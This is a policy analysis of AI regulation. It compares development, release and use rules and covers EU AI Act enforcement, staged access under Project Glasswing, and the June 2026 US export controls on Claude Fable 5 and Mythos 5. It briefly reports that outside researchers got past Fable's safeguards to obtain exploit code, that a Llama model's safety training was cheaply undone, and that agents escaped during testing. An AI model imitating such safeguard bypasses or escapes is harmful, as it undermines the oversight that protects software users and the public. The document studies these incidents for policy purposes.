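Penalties also do little to deter the worst attackers. A person planning mass murder already faces life in prison or execution, so extra years for using a chatbot will not change the decision. Some attackers expect to die in the attack, and others work for a foreign government that will never hand them over. Penalties mostly deter people with something to lose and a fair chance of being caught, such as employees and ordinary fraudsters.

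Rules on use are also harder to enforce when a model has many users. If a model has 100 million users and one in a million would attempt a serious crime with it, the police have to find 100 people, preferably before they act. The developer can make the crime harder for all of them by improving one filter. Some will get around the filter or switch to another model, but the police will have fewer people to find.

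Supporters of use rules would do better to reply with safeguards on the materials attackers need and the systems they target than with harsher penalties. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying, whichever model those customers consulted. The June order takes a similar approach to software by setting up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate how they find flaws and distribute repairs. It also promotes access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

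These defences are valuable because they also work against foreign, stolen and freely downloadable models, but they take time to put in place. A hospital may need months to replace old software, and in the meantime a model that finds thousands of flaws at once gives attackers many to exploit. Controlling the model's release can give defenders that time, which is a narrower and more convincing purpose than withholding its abilities permanently.

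### Comparing the rules directly

*Deployment rules* covers both rules on release and rules on use. They differ enough to need separate columns.

| | Development rules | Release rules | Use rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials know | Size and plan of the training run, and early test results | Test results for a finished model | What somebody actually did |
| Harms they reach | Escapes during tests, theft of weights, misuse by staff | Misuse by customers, and faults that tests can find | Fraud, discrimination, hacking and other acts by people the law can find |
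| Cost of a mistaken restriction | A useful model may never exist | A useful model arrives late or not at all | One person or company loses a legitimate use |
| Ways to evade them | Hidden runs, chips rented abroad | Keeping the model in-house, launching in another country | Acting anonymously or from abroad |
| Small firms and researchers | Little effect if only large runs count | A cost for each covered release | Little effect outside regulated sectors |
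| Inspection | Hard, and needs access to the company | Easier, because officials can run the model | Often depends on a victim's complaint |
| Reversing a decision | A halted run can resume | A refusal can be withdrawn, but a release of weights cannot | A court can overturn a penalty, but not undo the harm |

As a model moves from training to use, officials learn more about it but have fewer ways to prevent harm. During training, a regulator has every option open but can only guess what the model will be able to do. By the time a prosecutor knows exactly what happened, it is too late to prevent it. Release is an attractive point at which to act because officials have a real model to test and almost no one who might misuse it has access yet.

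Regulators can also discover their mistakes more easily when they restrict release than when they restrict development. If a regulator wrongly blocks a model's release, the model still exists, and a second team can test it and show that the decision was wrong. Wrongly forbidding a training run leaves no model to test. Nobody will learn whether the model would have helped to find a new drug or make a weapon, so the regulator could go on making the same mistake for years.

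The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting, would require permits for work on "advanced" AI. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would issue them. Its secretary could define "advanced", change the definition over time and have complete access to companies' data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Development permits do cover dangers inside a company that release permits would not. But a strong objection to the Act is that a university group might have to hire a lawyer to find out whether its experiment counted as advanced.

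Developers may be able to avoid release rules by exploiting the definition of "release". A developer could keep a powerful model in-house and sell only what it produces, such as finished software or designs for new drugs. Customers would never use the model itself, so a release licence might not apply. This option becomes more attractive as models do more of the work themselves. A developer could also call a wide launch a "preview" for partners. A statute can address previews by treating access for more than, say, 1,000 outsiders as a release, but models kept in-house need a rule on internal use.

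Legislators will have trouble separating rules on release from rules on development. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan House draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release could count as a rule on release, because it applies at that point, or as a rule on development, because the developer may have to retrain the model to comply. Companies would have a strong reason to argue for whichever reading freed them from the state's law.

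### Where one kind of rule can replace another

Only development rules can deal reliably with harm that occurs before release, such as an escape from a test or the theft of unreleased weights. A release licence could help indirectly. The regulator could demand training records and refuse a company that had tested carelessly, which would give any developer that hoped to sell the model a reason to be careful from the start. But a refusal would come too late to prevent an escape, and the threat of refusal would not deter a developer that never planned to sell the model.

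Rules on use are the only practical way to deal with harms that depend on the setting. The same model can help one employer write fair job advertisements and another screen out older applicants, and no one can predict from a test before release how each employer will use it. Blocking the model would deny it to both. Developers can make the model refuse some obviously unlawful requests, but a manager who wants to discriminate doesn't have to tell the model that.

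Release rules are hardest to replace when many strangers could use a model's abilities to cause a disaster. Penalties for misuse would come too late, and during training nobody knows how well the finished safeguards will work. Development rules can partly replace release rules by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from the training data. This is likely to work better for biology than for hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on making biological viruses without ruining a coding assistant, but finding a security flaw takes largely the same skills as repairing one.

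For ordinary fraud, rules on use can replace most of a release review, because losses are usually limited, victims complain and police can often trace the money. It would make little sense to delay a model's release by a month because someone might use it to write a convincing fake invoice. If a model could empty thousands of bank accounts in a night, prosecution alone would not be enough, and officials would need to review the model before its release.

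## Restrictions on a model found dangerous, from added safeguards to withdrawal

Officials who find a model dangerous have options besides a ban. A model that can break into banks' computer systems may be safe enough with a good filter, or if only the banks' own security staff can use it. The main restrictions follow, roughly from mildest to most severe. The order depends on the details, since a week's delay is milder than identity checks that last for years.

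| Restriction | Danger it reduces | Cost to legitimate users | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards, such as filters and monitoring | Misuse through the developer's own service | Needless refusals and less privacy | Yes, quickly |
| Removal of one capability | Misuse in one field, even by people who get past the filters | Specialists lose a tool, and related skills may suffer | Yes, if the developer kept an earlier copy |
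| Identity checks | Anonymous and repeated misuse | Loss of anonymity; some people cannot prove who they are | Yes, but personal data may already have leaked |
| Staged access | Misuse by the public while defenders prepare | Everyone outside the chosen group waits | Yes, by admitting more users |
| Delay | Faults that further tests could find, and attacks on systems that still need repair | Everyone waits | The model can come out later, but the lost time is gone |
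| Bar on release | All misuse by outsiders, unless someone steals the weights | Nobody outside the company can use the model | Yes |
| Withdrawal from the market | Further misuse of a model already on sale | Customers must rebuild products that depend on it | Yes, though customers may have left |
| Shutdown | Harm from running agents, including those inside the company | Every service built on the model stops at once | Yes, while the weights exist |
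| Deletion of the weights | Theft and any later use | The model's benefits are lost for good | Only by training it again |

### How the restrictions work

Developers can change a filter within hours, but even a filter with a low error rate can block many harmless requests. If a model receives 100 million harmless requests a day and one in 1,000 is blocked, the filter stops 100,000 of them daily. Security staff and biologists are affected most, because their ordinary work can look like preparation for an attack.

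To remove a capability, a developer can retrain the model without the relevant material or use further training to suppress the capability, though suppression may only hide it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama model with less than $200 of computing. The researchers had the model's weights, as would anyone who stole them, but customers of a hosted model do not. Before a regulator accepts that a capability is gone, testers should try to restore it with a little further training.

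Identity checks let a developer ban a person instead of an account, and they help the police trace crimes. The checks are less effective against attackers who use stolen identities. Toh and Jain propose stricter checks for more capable models. Anyone could use simple educational models anonymously, researchers and businesses would register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable, with their use recorded. They want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to set these tiers, because no one outside the company verifies how a developer classifies its own models.

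In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also takes the product back from customers who have it. For a model on the developer's own machines, a recall means switching off customers' access. It can do almost nothing about weights that people have already downloaded. Neither measure necessarily stops the developer from using the model internally, so neither would have stopped OpenAI's agents in July. Only shutting down every running copy does that, and a shutdown is hard on customers such as hospitals unless they can switch to an older model.

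Deleting a model's weights is rarely the best choice. Investigators may need them to find out why the model misbehaved, and keeping an encrypted copy offline protects them from theft nearly as well. A developer that still has its data and code can also train the model again. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and if training keeps becoming six times more efficient each year, an equally capable model would cost about $23 million a year later. Deletion makes more sense as a penalty. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent.

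### Staged access to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that could use the model to find and repair flaws in their software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The company chose this restriction itself, so the project is evidence about staged access but not about any government's power to impose it.

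Claude Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD. Willison (2026), an outside developer, supported the restriction in a blog post on the day of the announcement, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

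Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 projects found 6,202 high or critical flaws, by the model's estimate. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical in severity. Anthropic had reported about 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down so they had more time to write fixes.

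Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, since it was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw. But it had another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity to report, and it acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on already overstretched people.

By late May, staged access had therefore helped much more with finding flaws than with repairing them, at least in open-source software. More months of restricted access would help only if maintainers could use the time to make repairs. A government that imposes staged access to protect software should also pay people to write and test repairs. Anthropic's $4 million for open-source groups was far less than the $100 million of free use, most of which would produce more reports of flaws.

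The people left out have a good case for access, and Anthropic's own figures support it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including power, water and healthcare providers. The company estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme had about 200 organisations, so at most about one in a thousand of those who would probably need the tools had access.

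A small water company with its own control software gains little when Microsoft repairs Windows, and a young security firm has to compete with CrowdStrike, which got the model on the first day. Neither could appeal to anyone outside Anthropic.

The best reply is that repairs to widely used software also protect people who never had the model, and that each new member adds another way for access to leak. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 18% with 200 organisations, and a leak is practically certain with 200,000. A large programme therefore cannot rely on vetting alone, and the developer has to monitor how members use the model and be able to cut them off.

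On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer automatic blocks than ordinary customers face. Applications are fairer than invitations, but the company still decides who gets access. If a government ordered staged access, the law should require published criteria, reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal.

### The EU's graded powers

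The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a statute in force with graded restrictions. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. Its powers are in Articles 91 (information), 92 (evaluations), 93 (measures) and 101 (fines).

| Step | Main condition | Use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | None; it is informal | Yes |
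| Information request | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Yes, from 24 August |
| Model evaluation | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | None announced |
| Required mitigation | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | None announced |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Necessary and appropriate" | None announced |
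| Fine | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | None announced |

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission Q&A page, the AI Office calls technical dialogues with companies "a first tool of choice". It may use formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

It did so within weeks, sending its first formal requests on 24 August under the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they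 monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to reply.

The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's break-ins. By late November it had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had just reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

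Those proceedings could lead to fines, but the Commission does not have to open them before evaluating a model or asking for its withdrawal. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The European Commission's power to evaluate a model looks strong on paper. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission ask for the model's weights and all the access that employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so that the company does not learn what the test contains.

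Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, only the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Taken literally, this means the Commission needs more evidence to demand a better filter than a recall. A court would probably reject that reading, but the Commission could avoid the argument by evaluating a model before trying to remove it.

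A company can also settle by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a dialogue. The Commission can then make them binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct. For a fault in a filter or a test environment, a binding commitment may achieve as much as a restriction and take effect sooner.

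The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 applies the same 3% or €15 million maximum to those failures. A company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

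The Commission also relies on fines to enforce a recall, because Article 93 only lets it "request" one. A company that earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, mostly from one model, would lose less by paying a fine of 3% of its total revenue than by leaving the market for a year. The Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing, and few large companies would openly defy a regulator. But the Act would be stronger with a daily penalty that grew until the company complied.

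In urgent cases, the procedural rules let the Commission keep a model off the market after only a preliminary finding that the company broke the Act. The rules set no limit on how long the ban can last.

The Commission may not be able to use its powers in response to the July break-in. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act, which exempts research, covers models that escape during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, Stanciuc writes. There is also a gap for older models, because providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

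Staffing is another limit. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and others asked the EU to be ready to use every step up to removing a model from the market, and to develop the means to check companies' claims.

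Enforcement may be slow, judging by the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Act's duties took effect in August 2023, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but it fined no platform in the first year. A similar pace would be too slow for a model that its developer replaces every few months.

### Proportionality

A company that challenges a restriction in an EU court will probably argue that it is disproportionate. In its 1990 *Fedesa* judgment, which upheld a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice set out the usual test. The measure must be suited to a legitimate aim, the authority must choose the least burdensome measure that would achieve that aim, and the burden must not be out of proportion to it.

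Suppose the Commission bans a model because it completed a simulated attack on a company network. The ban serves its aim if it makes real attacks less likely, but the Commission will struggle to show this if three rivals already sell the same ability with weaker filters. The provider will then argue that staged access would have been enough. To succeed, it has to show that staged access protects people about as well, since an authority need not accept much weaker protection just because it is cheaper. If no milder measure would do, the court weighs the burden on the provider and its customers against the attacks that the ban prevents.

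EU judges usually give authorities considerable discretion on complex technical questions. They check whether the authority got its facts right, considered the relevant evidence and gave reasons. They also allow precaution. In 2002, in Pfizer's challenge to a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, the EU's lower court held that the institutions could act before scientists were certain of a risk, but not on a purely hypothetical one. The risk is well past hypothetical if a model completes the attack in three runs out of ten, but much closer to hypothetical if the only evidence is a forecast that the next model might be able to do so.

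Developers also have procedural rights. The Act's preamble (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*) gives them the protections of an EU product safety law where the Act's own protections are not enough. Under that law, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to reply.

### A break-even calculation

A short formula helps to compare the burden with the benefit. Restrict the model if

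p × H × e > C

Here *p* is the increase in the chance of harm from releasing the model without restrictions, *H* is the size of the harm in money, *e* is the share of the expected harm that the restriction prevents, and *C* is the cost of the restriction to everyone it makes worse off.

Suppose a restriction costs $200 million and would avert half of a $10 billion harm. Its expected benefit is $5 billion multiplied by *p*, the added probability of the harm due to the model, so it breaks even when *p* is 4%. The expected benefit is $300 million if *p* is 6%, but only $100 million if *p* is 2%.

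Passing this test does not show that a restriction is the best one available. Suppose the $200 million measure is a bar on release, and staged access would cost $50 million and avert 40% of the harm. With *p* at 8%, the two compare like this:

| | Expected harm averted | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | $320 million | $50 million | $270 million |
| Bar on release | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million |

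Barring release passes the test, but staged access is better. A bar costs $150 million more than staged access and prevents another tenth of the harm, which is worthwhile only if *p* is above 15%. Staged access breaks even at 1.25%, so with these figures officials should release the model if *p* is below 1.25%, use staged access if it is between 1.25% and 15%, and bar release if it is higher. Courts make a similar comparison when they ask about milder measures.

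It is easy to overestimate *e*, because attackers may switch to another model and defenders also lose a tool. A ban on a model like Mythos could increase the harm if it left thousands of flaws undiscovered until a foreign model found them.

### Where the calculation fails

Often nobody knows *p* to within a factor of ten. Suppose experts' estimates for the $10 billion harm run from 0.1% to 10%. A restriction that averts half of it is then worth between $5 million and $500 million, a range that includes the $200 million cost. Officials could average the lowest and highest estimates, which gives about 5% and favours restriction. But if the highest estimate were 7% instead of 10%, the average would fall to about 3.6% and favour release. The result depends almost entirely on the highest estimate, so companies and campaigners will fight over which expert's estimate that should be.

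The formula is more useful in reverse, to find the break-even probability. Officials can publish that figure, here 4%, along with their other assumptions, then ask whether the evidence makes a higher probability believable. Critics can then dispute a particular number, which is harder when the government just declares a model too dangerous.

Irreversible harm causes a different problem, because the formula assumes a single decision. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and a three-month delay costing $50 million would reveal which. Compared with immediate release, a permanent restriction is worth $50 million on average: $250 million of averted harm less the $200 million cost. If officials delay, then restrict the model only if *p* is 9%, they gain $250 million half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages $125 million, or $75 million after paying for the delay. Delaying is better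 than either immediate choice because officials can still release the model if *p* is 1%. Releasing the model first and studying it later would not have the same value, since nobody can undo an attack in the meantime.

The formula also works less well for very large harms. It treats a 4% chance of a $10 billion loss as equal to a 0.004% chance of a $10 trillion loss. A rich country can recover from the first, but the second is a large share of the world's annual output and would probably involve many deaths. Governments can reasonably pay more than the expected value to avoid a loss like the second, and for the worst cases they may prefer a fixed upper limit on the risk.

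### When a restriction should end

A restriction can also stop being justified. Article 93 sets neither an expiry date nor a review date for a measure. The procedural rules allow the Commission to reopen a case it has closed, for example if a company breaks its commitments, but do not require it to look again at a restriction that remains in force. A legislature could require a fresh review every 90 days, and sooner if any of these things happened:

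- The developer repaired the fault, and outside testers with enough time could not reproduce it.
- Defenders repaired most of the systems at risk.
- A comparable model became widely available, so the restriction no longer prevented much.
- Legitimate users turned out to be suffering much more than officials had expected.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If that is right, a restriction meant to give software defenders a head start will lose most of its value during that period, whether or not they have used the time well. A restriction on a model that helps people make viruses might need to last longer, because people's vulnerability to a virus can't be fixed with a software update.

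If the regulator misses a review, whether the restriction lapses or continues should depend on whether release can be reversed. For a model that stays on the developer's machines, the restriction should lapse unless the regulator renews it with current evidence, since the regulator can impose it again if problems arise. A bar on publishing weights should stay in place until the regulator decides, because a missed deadline would otherwise allow a release that nobody can reverse. The developer should then be able to ask a court to order a decision within, say, 30 days.

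## Emergency orders and the June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government in effect ordered two models off the market, something the European Commission has yet to do. A letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide, three days after releasing them. This is the clearest case so far of a government restricting a released model as too dangerous, and officials used a law written for other purposes.

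### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to everyone. Mythos had fewer, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for software defenders, could use it. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards, and it identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

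Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and at 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It would need a licence, "until further notice", to give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick gave no reason but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night but kept its older models available.

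Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained blocked until the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers could use it again on 1 July.

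S&P Global (2026) calls the end of the controls a partial reversal, whereas Anthropic announced that the controls on both models were gone. Both descriptions are partly true, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. No American statute, however, requires approval before a model goes on sale.

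Meanwhile, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company started with about 20 partners on 26 June. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July.

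It is unclear how much officials controlled the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared the names. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, says that the administration approved customers case by case, using criteria that outsiders could not identify. OpenAI complied with the request but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", DW reports. The delay was less disruptive than the Anthropic order because no customers had yet built products on GPT-5.6.

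### An export rule applied to a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually imposes these requirements through published rules. It can also send one company an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that the company needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and often follows them with a public rule.

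Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Export controls are harder to apply to the use of a model than to a shipment of chips. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on machines that Anthropic controls, and only text crosses the border. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would bring remote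 access under the controls, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

Use by foreigners inside the United States raises a similar problem. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable does not release controlled technology to the user, who never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

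The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with much work, yet the deemed export rule exempts finished programs. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises the separate possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That theory would justify controls on those answers much more easily than controls on a request for a recipe.

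The intelligence provision also fits badly, because it names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign national, including a Canadian lawyer with no connection to any military. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

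Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", which seems the better reading. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down. Lawfare dates the lawsuit to 22 June, while The Next Web (2026) and the Harvard essay date it to 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

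### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that people could get past Fable's safeguards and reach something with the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or take the model down. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company's "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls says it brushed off the first warnings.

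Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. His prepared testimony (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*) did not mention it, so the public explanation comes from his answers to questions. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, which Kessler would not confirm. According to S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an official assessment of the risk of letting the model spread. Asked whether BIS had done the assessment itself, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body.

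Kessler also presented the order as a step towards objective standards for the whole industry. Asked whether the administration would publish such rules, he answered, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). But when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer comes close to confirming the suspicion that the voluntary review set up by the June executive order depends on a threat.

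Anthropic disputed both the facts and the procedure. Its source told Fox Business that in the first call officials gave no details and asked the company to pull Fable within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, described the bypass as narrow and argued that every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases.

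The company wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay days earlier, with protections against political favouritism. The company's objection is consistent with his proposal, although a company that asks for regulation and then objects to being regulated invites some scepticism.

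### How well the order holds up

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's results are right, the demonstration added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. But officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities.

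Anthropic has the stronger case on the public record, because outsiders can repeat its comparison and the government has published no evidence. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, CAISI, which Kessler named as the source of risk assessments, thought well of the safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate.

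The comparison shows that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but it does not show whether the same prompts would also have worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Officials could have settled this by trying the technique on harder flaws that weaker models had missed. Anthropic's account also changed slightly. On 12 June it described a few minor, previously known flaws, and it mentioned exploit code only later.

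Both sides describe calls on the Friday and a letter the same evening, so Anthropic seems to have had only hours' notice. The speed alone would not have been a serious fault, but a company cannot fix a problem without knowing what worries the government, and Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence by the time it shut the models down.

The order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable, although the reported weakness was in Fable's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass, and Anthropic had chosen the partners who used it, so the Amazon report was a poor reason to cut them off. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff could also have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order as written also left American criminals free to use Fable.

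A narrower order would have made Fable pass all security-related requests to an older model. To use invented figures, suppose a serious bypass creates a 1% chance each day of a $10 billion attack, an expected loss of $100 million a day. If a worldwide shutdown costs users $20 million a day, it is worthwhile only if the chance that the bypass is serious exceeds 20%. If the narrower order costs $2 million a day and prevents the attack equally well, the chance need only exceed 2%. This example shows why officials with weak evidence should start with the narrower order.

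The eventual remedy was narrow. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government's pressure produced a stronger safeguard and promises of earlier testing and quicker warnings to officials, but it is hard to see why any of this required 18 days without the model.

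**Review.** Kessler said that is-informed letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the consultation process the law requires for controls on emerging technology, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade him to lift the order. Court review is limited because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency.

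Without a published standard, it was also impossible to rule out that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the case that Anthropic was the only target, though Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was threatened with prosecution.

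**Defenders and allies.** The approved American organisations lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer. They could still use Anthropic's older models, which limited the harm. The damage to American influence may last, because allies that lost a defensive tool overnight, with no explanation, have good reason to want one that Washington cannot switch off. Axios reports that the sudden loss reduced allies' cyber capabilities. By late July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch", according to a Reuters report cited by Politico.

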